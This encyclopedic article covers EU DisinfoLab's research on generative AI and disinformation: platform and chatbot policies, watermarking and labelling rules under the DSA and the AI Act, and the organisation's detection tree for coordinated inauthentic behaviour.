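# EU DisinfoLab's research on generative AI and disinformation

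## EU DisinfoLab and its work on AI

EU DisinfoLab is an independent non-profit organisation in Brussels that studies disinformation, exposes the campaigns behind it and recommends policies, mainly to EU institutions. Since 2023 it has also studied generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. It has compared the rules that social platforms and chatbot companies set for AI-generated falsehoods, revised its method for recognising coordinated campaigns, and built a public collection of resources, the *AI Disinfo Hub*.

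### Founding, method and money

Alexandre Alaphilippe co-founded the organisation in 2017, according to the think tank ITIF's profile *Alexandre Alaphilippe*, and is still its executive director. EU DisinfoLab's *Our team* lists a second founder, Gary Machado, as managing director and Maria Giovanna Sessa as research manager. The team of thirteen includes two interns and an outside consultant. Diana Wallis, a former vice-president of the European Parliament, sits on the board.

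The third founder, the researcher Nicolas Vanderbiest, was involved in an early controversy over EU DisinfoLab's handling of personal data. In the summer of 2018 the organisation studied the Twitter storm over Alexandre Benalla, an aide to the French president. It reported that a small number of very active accounts had strongly amplified the storm, and asked whether this was only activists sharing posts or also artificial inflation involving disinformation. According to *Décision quant au fond 13/2022* (2022), by Belgium's data protection regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, the team drew on data from 55,000 accounts and sorted more than 3,300 of them into four political communities. The regulator also recounted that EU DisinfoLab and Vanderbiest each put raw files containing personal data online before the study appeared, and that the French regulator had received more than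 240 complaints and queries by October. Enforcement Tracker, a database of data protection fines, lists EU DisinfoLab's fine as €2,700. The fine was small, but the privacy problem remains, because anyone who searches for coordinated accounts must process data about people who may have done nothing wrong.

EU DisinfoLab became known for two investigations. *Indian Chronicles*, published in December 2020, traced a 15-year operation by India's Srivastava Group, which revived defunct NGOs, impersonated dead people and used about 750 media outlets in 119 countries to push pro-Indian narratives. In September 2022, the organisation exposed Doppelganger, a Russian operation that clones the websites of European news media.

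For this kind of work, EU DisinfoLab monitors social platforms, uses open-source intelligence (evidence anyone can gather from public sources), and shares its findings through media partners. For its AI factsheets, it instead compares companies' published rules. Readers can therefore learn from the factsheets what a company has promised, but much less about how often AI-made falsehoods reach people.

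EU DisinfoLab's funding comes partly from the EU. Its *The challenge of safeguarding Europe's information integrity* (2026) presents three EU-funded projects: veraAI, on verification tools; ATHENA, on foreign information manipulation; and EDMO BELUX 2.0, a fact-checking and research hub for Belgium and Luxembourg. Private foundations have also contributed. Luminate's *EU DisinfoLab* lists three grants between 2022 and 2024 totaling US$307,000, the largest being $200,000 for project work in 2024 and 2025. EU DisinfoLab says that no funding relationship may compromise the integrity of its work.

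EU DisinfoLab also lobbies for funding. It wants the EU's 2028–2034 budget to reserve money for civil society groups that counter disinformation, under a programme named AgoraEU, and it has proposed an independent endowment. It argues that regulators depend on evidence from such groups, while short project grants make it hard to keep skilled staff and American funding is shrinking. EU DisinfoLab stands to gain if the argument succeeds, but at least one relevant figure comes from outside the organisation. The European Commission confirmed that 189 people were enforcing the Digital Services Act in June 2026, against a target of 270 for the year.

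### What counts as disinformation

In an introductory booklet for EU DisinfoLab, Sessa, Miguel Serrano and colleagues define disinformation as the creation, presentation and spreading of verifiably false or misleading information to deceive the public, for political purposes or economic gain. The definition excludes falsehoods passed on by mistake and claims that a government or parliament merely dislikes. Misinformation is a broader term that covers false content regardless of intent, and EU DisinfoLab uses it in the titles of its factsheets on platforms and chatbots. The broader term suits a study of moderation rules because a moderator can usually see that a post is false but can seldom establish why someone posted it.

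EU policy also uses the term foreign information manipulation and interference (FIMI), which the EU's diplomatic service coined. It refers to behaviour, most of which is legal. As Sessa and colleagues explain, FIMI involves a third country, a manipulative pattern, coordination and an intent to harm, but the information may be true. FIMI is therefore broader than disinformation in that respect, but narrower because the actor must be foreign.

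AI-generated content is made entirely by an AI system, while AI-manipulated content is real material that someone has altered with one. The hub lists examples of both. Fraudsters advertised seeds for colourful, oversized flowers that exist only in AI-generated pictures. After the killing of a protester in Minneapolis in January 2026, a manipulated image circulated that showed the victim holding a gun instead of a phone. Manipulated images can be harder to refute because most of the picture is authentic, and a search for the original will confirm the place, the day and the people.

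AI is neither necessary nor sufficient for disinformation. In *Information manipulation in the age of generative artificial intelligence*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bentzen (2025) cites the AI Act's definition of a deepfake, which requires that the content appreciably resemble existing people, objects, places or events and falsely appear authentic. The definition does not require harm, and Bentzen notes that people also use the technology for entertainment and communication. Bentzen adds that the 2024 elections still saw more "cheap fakes", made with conventional editing, than deepfakes.

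At the end of November 2026, the Belgian newspaper *Le Soir* published a fake edition of itself as a tribute to the fake *Soir* that resistance fighters printed in 1943 to mock the Nazi occupiers. EU DisinfoLab's newsletter, *Disinfo Update* (2026), announced a debate with Alaphilippe on what such parody can offer against disinformation. A parody contains false statements, but its makers, unlike people who create disinformation, want readers to get the joke. A picture or clip from a parody can still deceive people if someone copies it without its context.

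The hub's scope is wider than the booklet's definition. Its editors include AI content that does harm "intentionally or not". This covers chatbot errors, which are not meant to deceive, and non-consensual sexual images, which harm the person shown even if no viewer believes they are real.

### The EU rules behind the work

EU DisinfoLab measures companies against three sets of rules. The first is the Digital Services Act (DSA), which the EU adopted in 2022 and which has applied to the largest services since August 2023 and to the rest since February 2024. Very large online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess and reduce the systemic risks of their services, including risks to elections, and the act lists marking deepfakes as one possible measure. The second is the Code of Practice on Disinformation, a voluntary agreement that companies and other organisations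 revised in 2022. Under its 15th commitment, signatories that run AI systems or carry AI-made content agree to take into account the AI Act's transparency duties and its list of banned manipulative practices. On 1 July 2025 the code became a code of conduct under the DSA, which ties it to the audits of large platforms, though signing remains voluntary. The third is the AI Act of 2024. Its Article 50 requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a machine-readable form and requires those who use such systems to disclose deepfakes, with a lighter duty for evident satire and art. The act as adopted set these duties to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market more time to mark their output.

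These rules are still changing. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, which subjects it to the DSA's strictest obligations after a four-month transition. From 10 to 23 November, the Commission consulted on revised election guidelines that cover generative AI.

EU DisinfoLab wants strict enforcement of both acts and opposes the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's package of amendments to EU digital law, which it sees as deregulation presented as simplification. It points out that a significant number of member states lack the national bodies meant to enforce the two acts. It is more critical of the code, which it has refused to sign, arguing that the code adds little to existing law, takes up a great deal of civil society's time and gives platforms "reputational cover". It still has reason to read the code closely, because critics can hold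 companies that sign it to their written commitments.

### Publications and webinars

EU DisinfoLab published its first work on AI in September 2023, a factsheet on how the major platforms treat AI-manipulated or AI-generated misinformation. It updated the factsheet in December 2023 and again in June 2024, when it found that platforms still relied mainly on labels. In August 2024, the organisation revised its 2021 "detection tree" for coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), the non-organic spreading of content, usually through fake accounts. In a companion report in January 2025, it scored past campaigns on 50 indicators of CIB and displayed the results visually. On 27 February 2025, it published *Terms of (dis)service*, which compares the misinformation policies of text-generating chatbots.

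Since then most of its output on AI has been webinars, newsletter items and the hub. The webinars began earlier, in April 2024, when the journalist Craig Silverman spoke about AI tools for digital investigations. Sessions on election risks, detection research and the law followed that year. In 2025 Sophia Freuden of the American Sunlight Project spoke about LLM grooming, which means publishing propaganda in bulk so that language models learn or retrieve it, and Zuzanna Wojciak of the human rights organisation WITNESS discussed whether AI detection tools work. The 2026 webinars have covered the psychology of people who believe AI-made falsehoods, AI companions, legal responsibility for AI content under the DSA, and China's AI strategy.

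EU DisinfoLab held two more webinars in November 2026. The first, on 5 November, covered AI hype and whether exaggerated promises about the technology can themselves work as disinformation. On 19 November, Jon Roozenbeek of the University of Cambridge presented a tool that tracks the daily price of fake accounts. Most of the webinars feature outside speakers, whose conclusions are their own.

### veraAI

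EU DisinfoLab wrote the revised detection tree and the visual assessment as part of veraAI ("VERification Assisted by Artificial Intelligence"), a research project under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, with additional funding from the British and Swiss governments. The project started on 15 September 2022 and was planned to last 36 months. It ended in the autumn of 2025 after an extension, according to its *Dissemination and Outreach Activities Report*. Its fourteen partners included the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, the news agency AFP and the University of Sheffield, whose professor Kalina Bontcheva was the project's scientific director.

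The veraAI partners set out to build AI tools that help journalists and fact-checkers verify text, images, video and audio in several languages. They wanted the tools to explain their verdicts and to leave the decision to a person. Many people use the project's tools through the InVID-WeVerify plugin, a browser extension for checking content. The project description on CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists more than 53,000 users for the plugin, and EU DisinfoLab now reports more than 150,000. Not all of that growth can be credited to veraAI, because the plugin is older than the project, and the number of users does not measure the tools' accuracy. DW Innovation's *Completing vera.ai* stresses that this was a research project and that not every result was meant to become a finished product.

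The project plan listed EU DisinfoLab, Deutsche Welle, AFP and the European Broadcasting Union among the user partners whose journalists and fact-checkers would validate the results. EU DisinfoLab also contributed the research on coordinated behaviour, hosted webinars for the project and promoted its work at the annual #Disinfo conference, which drew more than 600 people to Ljubljana in October 2025. The project also had some connection to policy through Bontcheva, who later became chair of a working group for the EU's code of practice on the transparency of AI-generated content, which is meant to help companies comply with Article 50.

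### The AI Disinfo Hub

The hub is a single long web page for researchers, policymakers and the general public. It opens with summaries of recent news and a list of events and jobs. A multimedia section collects webinars and podcasts by EU DisinfoLab and others. Three dated lists follow, covering research, policy and regulation, and miscellaneous readings. The page ends with tools, including deepfake detectors and verification courses, and a directory of initiatives and organisations.

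The dates on the lists show how the editors' attention has shifted. The oldest research entries, from 2024, are largely about elections and deepfakes, including *AI-pocalypse Now? Disinformation, AI, and the super election year*. The 2025 entries cover chatbots far more, including audits of how often they repeat Russian propaganda and a European Broadcasting Union study that found AI assistants misrepresent news content 45% of the time. By 2026 there are many entries on "AI slop", cheap synthetic material that people publish in bulk, often for advertising revenue, and several on companion apps that simulate a friend or partner. The editors still cover elections, and in April 2026 they added two reports that discuss AI in election campaigns, one of which is about Hungary's campaign.

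The lists reflect what researchers and journalists chose to study and what the editors noticed, so they don't measure the threat itself. They also contain mistakes. Several items appear twice, and some descriptions in the tools section are under the wrong heading. For example, the entry for an AI content farm detector describes Deezer's detector for AI music.

According to a disclaimer at the foot of the page, the listed articles and resources "do not necessarily represent EU DisinfoLab's position". The editors present the hub as a way to give a voice to the whole community that works against AI-made disinformation, and members of that community disagree with one another. In July 2025 the hub listed a report from the American Sunlight Project under the title *Bad actors are grooming LLMs to produce falsehoods*. Three months later it listed a *Misinformation Review* study that attributes chatbots'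 references to Kremlin disinformation to gaps in the available information rather than to manipulation. EU DisinfoLab's own chatbot factsheet appears in the policy list among hundreds of works by others, identified only by the author's name.

The page lists its last update as 10 July 2026. EU DisinfoLab's newsletter, *Disinfo Update* (2026), has more recent AI news, including items in the 18 November issue under the heading "AI Disinfo Watch".

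## Labels and rules on platforms and chatbots

Social platforms mostly promise to counter AI-made falsehoods by labeling posts made or altered with AI. Chatbot companies rely on terms of service that forbid certain uses of their products.

### How a label reaches a post

A platform can learn that a picture is AI-made if the uploader ticks a box to say so. It can also check its own records for pictures made with its generator, and scan files for marks left by other companies' generators. People who want to deceive won't tick the box, so labeling their posts depends on the marks.

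One kind of mark is provenance data, a record attached to a file that shows where it came from. Under C2PA, the main open standard, the generator or camera signs this record so that software can later check whether anyone has tampered with it. Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers have adopted the standard, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). The signature makes the record hard to forge, but a screenshot doesn't preserve the record, and some platforms strip it from uploads. Many authentic photographs also have no C2PA record, so a missing record doesn't show whether an image is authentic.

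A watermark is part of the content itself. In an image, it can be a pattern of pixel changes too faint to see. In text, the generator can favour some words over others in a pattern that the company's software detects statistically. A watermark can therefore survive a screenshot or copying and pasting, but heavy editing can destroy it, and a short text has too few words for a clear pattern. In August 2026, the AI company Anthropic began using both methods for its Claude models, a watermark for text and C2PA data for image files. It says the text watermark survives light editing. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (2026), some people objected that watermarks make AI writing worse, but experts rejected this claim.

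Neither method helps with a generator that adds no mark. Anyone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the marking off.

### Five platforms' rules in 2023

Raquel Miguel, a senior researcher at EU DisinfoLab, compared the rules of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and X in the factsheet *Platforms' Policies on AI-Manipulated and Generated Misinformation* (2023). Miguel used a framework that the organisation had already applied to falsehoods about elections, health and climate change. For each platform, the factsheet records how the company defines AI content, which uses it allows and bans, and what it does about violations. The table summarises the second version, which includes changes that Meta and YouTube announced in November 2023.

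| Platform | Banned | Expressly allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Misleading edits that an average person would not notice; AI-made video that passes for authentic | Parody and satire; video edited only to omit or reorder words |
| Instagram | Nothing specific to AI, apart from undisclosed AI content in political ads | No list |
| YouTube | Manipulated content that misleads users and poses a serious risk of egregious harm | Parody and satire, with more latitude for content about public figures |
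| TikTok | Realistic scenes without a label; the likeness of a child or private adult; fake endorsements by public figures; edits that may mislead about real events | Public figures in some contexts, such as art and education |
| X | Deceptive media likely to cause widespread confusion, endanger public safety or do serious harm | Memes, satire, cartoons and commentary |

Miguel also compared whether the five platforms could label a post, downrank it (show it to fewer people), demonetise it (stop the uploader earning from it), give the account a strike that counts towards suspension, or remove the post. On paper, all five could take nearly all of these actions, although Miguel found TikTok's position on removal unclear. But Miguel counted an action even when only a platform's general rules applied, so the comparison makes the rules on AI look more complete than they were.

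Suppose someone uses AI to make a video in which an election candidate admits to taking bribes. Under the 2023 rules, Facebook would remove it because it shows the candidate saying words they never said. Facebook makes an exception for videos that only cut or reorder a person's real words, so it would not remove a confession made that way. Fact-checkers could still rate the clip false, and Facebook would then label and downrank it. Instagram would also depend on fact-checkers. YouTube would require the uploader to disclose the use of AI and would show a more prominent label because the subject is an election, but would remove the video only if it broke another rule. TikTok would ban the video if it was unlabelled. X would either remove it or add a warning, depending on how much confusion or harm it judged the video likely to cause.

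If the forger types the same confession as a quotation, the post contains no footage, face or voice, so the rules on manipulated media hardly apply. Moderators must rely on general misinformation rules, which often require a risk of physical harm or interference with voting, and an invented bribe may involve neither. Miguel sees this neglect of text as a sign that the platforms had not caught up with generative AI. The gap is less serious for a single post, since people could always type a false quotation, than when someone uses AI to write thousands of versions for fake accounts. Moderators then need to look at the accounts as well as the words.

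Miguel found the rules hard to use even where they applied. Many policy pages had no date, and some platforms listed banned content without explaining whether they would remove, label or downrank it. Several policies depended on whether a post might mislead people, a subjective test that lets uploaders claim they were only joking. Miguel credited Facebook and Instagram with sharing fact-checkers' ratings, and TikTok with protecting the likeness of young people.

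Miguel ends the second version by recommending that platforms respond to generative AI as they did to COVID-19, when they wrote new rules on health falsehoods, worked with medical experts and built information pages. Miguel also asked for a framework for applying the DSA's risk assessments to AI content, so that companies would not assess it arbitrarily, and for clearer rules on what each party, including users, is responsible for. The comparison with COVID-19 is limited because platforms could ask health authorities whether a claim about vaccines was true, but no comparable authority can tell them quickly whether a candidate took a bribe.

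### Meta's move from removal to labels

By June 2024, when EU DisinfoLab published the third version, the platforms were using more similar terms. In September 2023, only Facebook and TikTok mentioned artificial intelligence in their disinformation policies, but Miguel now found references to AI-generated content at Meta, YouTube and TikTok. All five platforms had also signed a voluntary pledge in February 2024 to counter deepfakes meant to mislead voters.

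Miguel (2024) described the individual changes in a July article. YouTube introduced a tool that creators must use to disclose realistic AI content, but not animation, obvious fantasy or the use of AI as a production aid. The tool depended largely on creators' honesty. TikTok began to automatically label some uploads made with other companies' AI tools, while X made no changes.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, made the largest change. From May 2024 it planned to label images, video and audio "Made with AI" if they contained standard industry marks or the uploader had disclosed that they were AI-generated. From July it would remove content that broke its rule on manipulated video only if the content also broke another rule, such as those against voter interference or harassment. The candidate's fake confession, which Facebook would have removed in 2023, would therefore probably stay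 up with a label. If fact-checkers rated it false, Meta would show it to fewer people and cover it with a more detailed notice.

Miguel considered this a possible step backward, because the other rules may not cover all the harm that AI fakes can do. The article argues that labels should complement other measures and should not exempt harmful content from removal. It also objects that platforms relied on users and AI companies to identify AI content and made little effort to detect it themselves, so unmarked content could go undetected. The platforms also still ignored AI-written text, although OpenAI had recently disclosed that influence operations were using its tools to produce it.

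Labels may also be inadequate because a viewer who sees "Made with AI" learns how the clip was produced, but not that the candidate never confessed. Harmless holiday pictures may carry the same label. However, Miguel had no evidence on how labels change what viewers believe, and wrote in 2023 that it was too early to judge their effectiveness. The verdict is based on sound reasoning about the rules rather than on measured effects.

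### How often platforms apply labels

The labels have changed since the factsheet. DAIDAC's *Can We Trust AI Labels?* describes an "AI info" icon on Meta's platforms and a "CR" badge on LinkedIn. Users who select the badge can see details such as the software or camera used, the creation date and the organisation that issued the record.

In October 2025 Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta of Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested whether platforms label AI content as promised. They published 516 posts over three weeks and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to do so. An important strength of the test is that the auditors knew where their own material came from.

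Indicator ran a second audit in March 2026, posting more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, but both missed some items. Results also varied by generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. Labelling can therefore work when one company marks its output and another reads the mark. Indicator used well-known generators from companies that have committed to marking their output. A careful forger would choose a tool that adds no marks, or would remove them, so labels are probably rarer on deliberately deceptive posts than on Indicator's test posts.

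AI Forensics, a non-profit that investigates platforms' algorithms, instead examined what people find when they search. About half of the posts with AI imagery in TikTok's search results had a label. On Instagram the share was 23%, or three of only 13 posts. More than 80% of the AI content looked photorealistic. On TikTok, over 80% of the AI content came from accounts that specialise in automated AI production. This method gives a better picture of what users see than Indicator's, but the researchers had to judge for themselves which images were synthetic and could not count fakes they did not recognise.

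### The EU's code on marking and labelling

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required measures that platforms and AI companies had mostly promised voluntarily. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how to comply. Signing is voluntary, but the Commission accepts the code as a way to demonstrate compliance. Companies that don't sign must show that their own methods are adequate.

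Companies that provide generators must normally mark output with both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Very short text is exempt, and the duty clearly applies above 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. Providers must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. They may restrict the tool for text watermarks to verified experts, including journalists, fact-checkers and researchers, because its results can be misleading.

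The code's second part is for deployers, the organisations that use AI to publish content. Munch (2026) explains in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that the icon or label they put on deepfakes must be clearly noticeable, though on art and satire it must not spoil the work. AI-written text on matters of public interest also needs a label, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

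The rules on text partly address Miguel's complaint, but the candidate's invented quotation would still be too short for a watermark, and the forger would be unlikely to label it voluntarily. The code is also weakest where Indicator found failures. Signatories that run a platform or search engine are only "encouraged" to preserve the metadata in other people's uploads. Google and Meta have both signed, so they have firm duties for the generators they make but only a recommendation for the content they host.

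By 18 November 2026 the code had 266 signatories, according to the European Commission (2026). They include OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, but not TikTok, X or X's sister company xAI. Those three must still obey the AI Act. On 12 August Indicator reported that it had found free detection tools for only six of thirteen companies and had fooled all but one of the tools.

EU DisinfoLab does not appear to have published a position on this code or on watermarking. WITNESS, which belonged to a working group on the code, called for stronger standards while it was being drafted. EU DisinfoLab's view of labels suggests that it would also want stronger standards, along with other duties that labels cannot replace.

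### Chatbots' terms of service

Sessa applied a similar method to text-generating chatbots in EU DisinfoLab's *Terms of (dis)service* (2025). The factsheet covers 11 leading chatbots, including ChatGPT, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok-2. Sessa took them from a selection by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources. The factsheet checks whether the companies' terms mention misinformation or related abuses such as scams and impersonation. It also compares how the companies moderate content, how users can report problems, and what happens to users who break the rules.

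Some companies did not mention misinformation, and those that did rarely defined it. Their strictest bans generally concerned hate speech. Users could not tell who would enforce the rules, how long a suspension would last or how suspension differed from termination. Several companies mentioned a mix of human and automated review, but none disclosed how many moderators it had, where they worked or which languages they covered. Reporting channels prioritized security flaws over false content.

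Most companies also made users responsible for checking the chatbot's answers. Sessa saw this as an apparent attempt to avoid liability for false answers, and noted that the terms described users' obligations in detail but the companies' own only superficially. The terms can therefore deter someone who wants to produce propaganda, but they don't help a person who asks an honest question and gets a false answer.

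Sessa relied on public documents and warned that they might have gaps. A company may moderate more or less carefully than its terms suggest. The AI Accountability Lab, which separately compared chatbot terms, had trouble finding the right documents. A link to Microsoft Copilot's terms led to a marketing page, and a link in the terms for Google's Gemini led back to the same terms. Sessa also expected matters to get worse, citing OpenAI's removal of some content warnings and an "Unhinged Mode" that xAI had introduced in Grok-2.

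### What the DSA requires of a chatbot

Sessa countered the companies' attempts to limit their liability by pointing out that the DSA obliges online platforms to remove illegal content quickly once they know of it. This is a weak basis for action on misinformation, because most false statements are legal. Miguel noted that the act mentions disinformation only in its recitals, the explanatory part of the law. EU lawmakers also wrote the removal rule for services that store users' posts, whereas a chatbot composes its own answers.

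The duties to assess and reduce systemic risks are more useful, since they cover harm to elections even when the content is legal. No chatbot was subject to them when Sessa wrote. ChatGPT became the first when it was designated in August 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026).

It is still unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and OpenAI reports 159.1 million users of its search function in the EU, but ChatGPT gives many answers without searching the web. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that OpenAI may have to assess the chat function too, as a "related system" of the search service. If regulators reject that reading, OpenAI would have to assess the risk that ChatGPT finds a false story about a candidate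 online and repeats it, but perhaps not the risk that the model produces the same story without searching.

The designation could also make studies like Sessa's less dependent on published terms. OpenAI will have to undergo independent audits and give vetted researchers data for studies of systemic risk. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, will have a right to data publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface.

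### The free-speech objection

Stricter rules on misinformation may also restrict legitimate speech. Jordi Calvet-Bademunt, writing for the think tank The Future of Free Speech, argues that AI companies' usage policies work as private regulation of speech because they affect what people can look up and express. A vague ban could stop a chatbot from helping someone write satire or explain an unpopular scientific view. Calvet-Bademunt proposes judging such bans by the test in Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which requires a restriction to be set out in a clear rule, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim.

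Still, this test supports much of Sessa's criticism. A ban on "misinformation" that never defines the word is unclear, and a definition would help users as well as regulators. EU DisinfoLab's own definition of disinformation requires verifiable falsehood and an intent to deceive, so it would not cover satire or honest mistakes. Companies can also prohibit conduct such as impersonation without ruling on every disputed claim.

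This reply works less well for chatbots than for platforms, because a chatbot has little evidence of why someone wants a text or what they will do with it. The necessity requirement also supports Meta's move to labels, since a label restricts speech less than removal does. The right response to the candidate's fake confession may depend on timing. Months before an election, a label and a public denial might be enough. On the eve of the vote, few people would hear the denial in time, so the argument for removal would be much stronger.

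## Detecting campaigns by how they behave

Labels and watermarks apply to individual files. To expose coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB), investigators also need to establish whether the accounts spreading a file are working together to deceive people.

Checking whether AI made a file doesn't show whether the campaign spreading it is deceptive. Suppose 200 fake accounts pose as local voters and post a genuine photograph of an overcrowded hospital just before an election. Software that detects AI content would correctly find none, and the caption might be true. The accounts would still mislead people about who is angry and how many people are.

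AI content can also deceive people without a campaign or a network of accounts. One YouTube video, presented as satire and probably made with OpenAI's Sora, was about a family in Germany receiving €6,000 a month in welfare benefits. Someone else reposted it on TikTok as real, and that copy got 1.7 million views, according to Indicator.

### Fake accounts or fake popularity

Facebook introduced the term CIB in July 2018, after Russia's Internet Research Agency had used the platform to influence the 2016 US election. Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024) trace how the definition changed in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*. At first it covered any group of pages or people that worked together to mislead others about who they were or what they were doing. In October 2019 the company added that fake accounts must be central to the operation. Facebook said in *How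 We Respond to Inauthentic Behavior on Our Platforms* (2019) that it would also remove real accounts directly involved in a domestic campaign, but only if the campaign relied on fake ones. Meta's current policy, *Inauthentic behaviour*, still requires false identities to be central.

EU DisinfoLab researcher Ana Romero Vicente (2024), in *Revisit the Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour detection tree*, defines coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB) by how content spreads. People who coordinate to make a message look more popular than it is are engaging in CIB, whether their accounts are fake or real and whether they post by hand or use software. Romero Vicente argues for a common definition because EU law doesn't contain a precise one and each platform currently decides for itself what counts as CIB.

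If a public relations firm paid 200 real people to post the same complaint as if each had thought of it alone, EU DisinfoLab would call this coordinated inauthentic behaviour (CIB). Meta probably would not, since everyone uses their own name. Meta has had a separate category for networks of mostly authentic users since 2021, but it applies when they systematically break other rules to cause harm. The EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, is closer to Meta and describes CIB as the work of multiple fake or inauthentic accounts.

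Meta's narrower definition has the advantage that a platform can often establish from its own records that an account is fake, whereas "non-organic" spread is a matter of judgement. A trade union that gives its members a message to post is also coordinating real people. EU DisinfoLab's method excludes the union if its members are open about what they are doing, because it requires participants in CIB to share the goal of deceiving others. But outsiders can rarely observe a goal directly, so they have to infer it from behaviour.

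Mistakes in detection are a political risk as well as a technical one. *Coordinated sharing behaviour detection and disinformation campaign modelling methods* (Giglietto, Marino and colleagues, 2025), a report for the veraAI project, passes on a warning from researchers in the field that detection tools may disproportionately target marginalised communities. Giglietto's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior* cites researchers who argue that Meta's use of that term shifts responsibility onto outsiders and draws attention away from the platform.

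### The four branches of the detection tree

EU DisinfoLab published its first detection tree in 2021, as four blog posts by its researcher Antoine Grégoire. In one example, after the organisation published *Indian Chronicles*, a network of Twitter accounts attacked it with very similar posts, some less than three seconds apart. Twitter later removed about 600 accounts (Grégoire, 2021, *The Coordination Assessment*).

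In August 2024 Romero Vicente combined and updated the four posts. Investigators apply all four branches of the tree together, rather than following a series of yes-or-no questions to a verdict, as its name might suggest. Romero Vicente (2025) stresses in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour Detection Tree* that no single feature can prove CIB.

The coordination branch covers signs that accounts are following a plan, such as similar creation dates, similar posting times, or the same text in several languages. If 200 accounts created in one week all post a candidate's fake confession within two minutes, that is unlikely to be a coincidence. But real people often coordinate on social media too, so Grégoire advised investigators to show both that the accounts form a distinct network and that they act together, since either finding alone is common and innocent.

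To assess authenticity, investigators look for accounts, content or engagement that misrepresent what they are. An account may have a stolen profile picture, or may suddenly become active after years of silence. Investigators can also spot a network from its engagement numbers. *The Impact Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021) describes how videos from Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network, had more likes than views.

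In the source branch, investigators try to identify who is behind the campaign by looking at which accounts posted first, who registered them, and what metadata the files contain. This is difficult because the operators are trying to hide, and the first account to post may belong to someone they hired. Operators' mistakes can help investigators. During the investigation that led to *Indian Chronicles*, EU DisinfoLab found two supposedly separate organisations whose websites linked to each other's Twitter accounts, which suggested that the same people ran both.

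The last branch covers distribution and impact. Signs include peripheral accounts that repeatedly amplify a few central ones, the use of several platforms, and promotion by influencers or news media. A large volume of posts doesn't guarantee a large audience. Grégoire cites a Stanford study of about 8,500 pro-government Serbian accounts that posted 43 million tweets. The median account received four reactions in its lifetime, and 3,244 accounts received none.

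### Which signs survive generative AI

AI makes campaigns harder to detect from repetition or careless work. *The Authenticity Assessment* (Grégoire, 2021) told investigators to look for spelling mistakes, stolen photographs and mismatched ears. Another sign was a set of profile pictures with the eyes in exactly the same position, a flaw of the image generators then in use. An operator can now use AI to give each of 200 accounts a different face and a fluent, differently worded version of the same claim.

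The revised tree takes account of this. In Giglietto and colleagues' summary of it, AI helps operators create convincing personas, vary their content and produce engagement at scale. AI can also hide traces of the source or plant misleading ones. Romero Vicente's 2025 version still lists poor translation and typing errors among the signs of inauthenticity. These errors can expose careless operators, but fluent writing is no longer much evidence that an account is genuine.

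Timing and infrastructure are harder to disguise. The 200 differently worded posts must still appear while the story is fresh, and they may link to the same website or come from the same devices. Operators can spread out their posts and hide their IP addresses, but this takes effort and slows the campaign, and some don't seem to bother. In September 2026 ISD's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour* listed an investigation of Matryoshka, a pro-Russian operation that targeted regional elections in Germany, under the title "An old dog with no new tricks".

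Groups like EU DisinfoLab often can't get the strongest technical evidence. Platforms can see IP addresses and devices, but outside researchers usually see only public posts, which have become harder to collect. The veraAI partners ran an alert system that began with 1,225 Facebook pages and groups known for sharing false stories and found 2,126 more accounts in ten months. The system depended on CrowdTangle, Meta's tool for tracking public posts, which Meta closed in August 2024.

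Another veraAI tool, CooRTweet, works with whatever data a researcher can obtain. It connects accounts that repeatedly share the same text, link, image or video within a short time. Its developers tested it on Twitter data that included 801 accounts known to belong to a campaign by South Korea's intelligence service, and it found 737 of them, or 92%. It found nearly all of these through shared retweets. When the developers matched only the text of original tweets, it found fewer than one in five of the campaign's accounts. The retweet result is encouraging for investigators who face AI-written posts, because rewording a post doesn't hide a shared link or retweet.

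But the 92% is only the share of known accounts that the software found, and it doesn't show how many innocent accounts were also caught. The network the software drew contained 24,507 accounts, so more than 23,000 were not on the list. Some may have been undiscovered agents, but many were probably ordinary users who shared popular posts. A stricter setting reduced the network to 5,042 accounts and still caught 687 of the known ones. Someone must still examine the remaining accounts before accusing anyone.

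Romero Vicente calls AI both "enemy & ally" because it can also help detect campaigns, by finding patterns in large datasets and recognising infrastructure that operators have used before. Some researchers now use language models to match posts by meaning, which could connect differently worded versions of the fake confession. But people who independently share an opinion also write posts with similar meanings, so this method needs other evidence of coordination even more than text matching does.

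### The 50-indicator score

In January 2025 EU DisinfoLab turned the tree into a scoring method. *Visual assessment of Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour in disinformation campaigns* (Romero-Vicente, 2025) checks a campaign for 50 equally weighted indicators of CIB. The score is the percentage found, so 40 indicators give 80%. Four gauges show the results for coordination, authenticity, source, and distribution and impact, and a fifth shows the overall score. The gauges are red below 25%, yellow from 25% to 75% and green above that. Green therefore means CIB is likely, which may confuse readers who expect red to signal danger.

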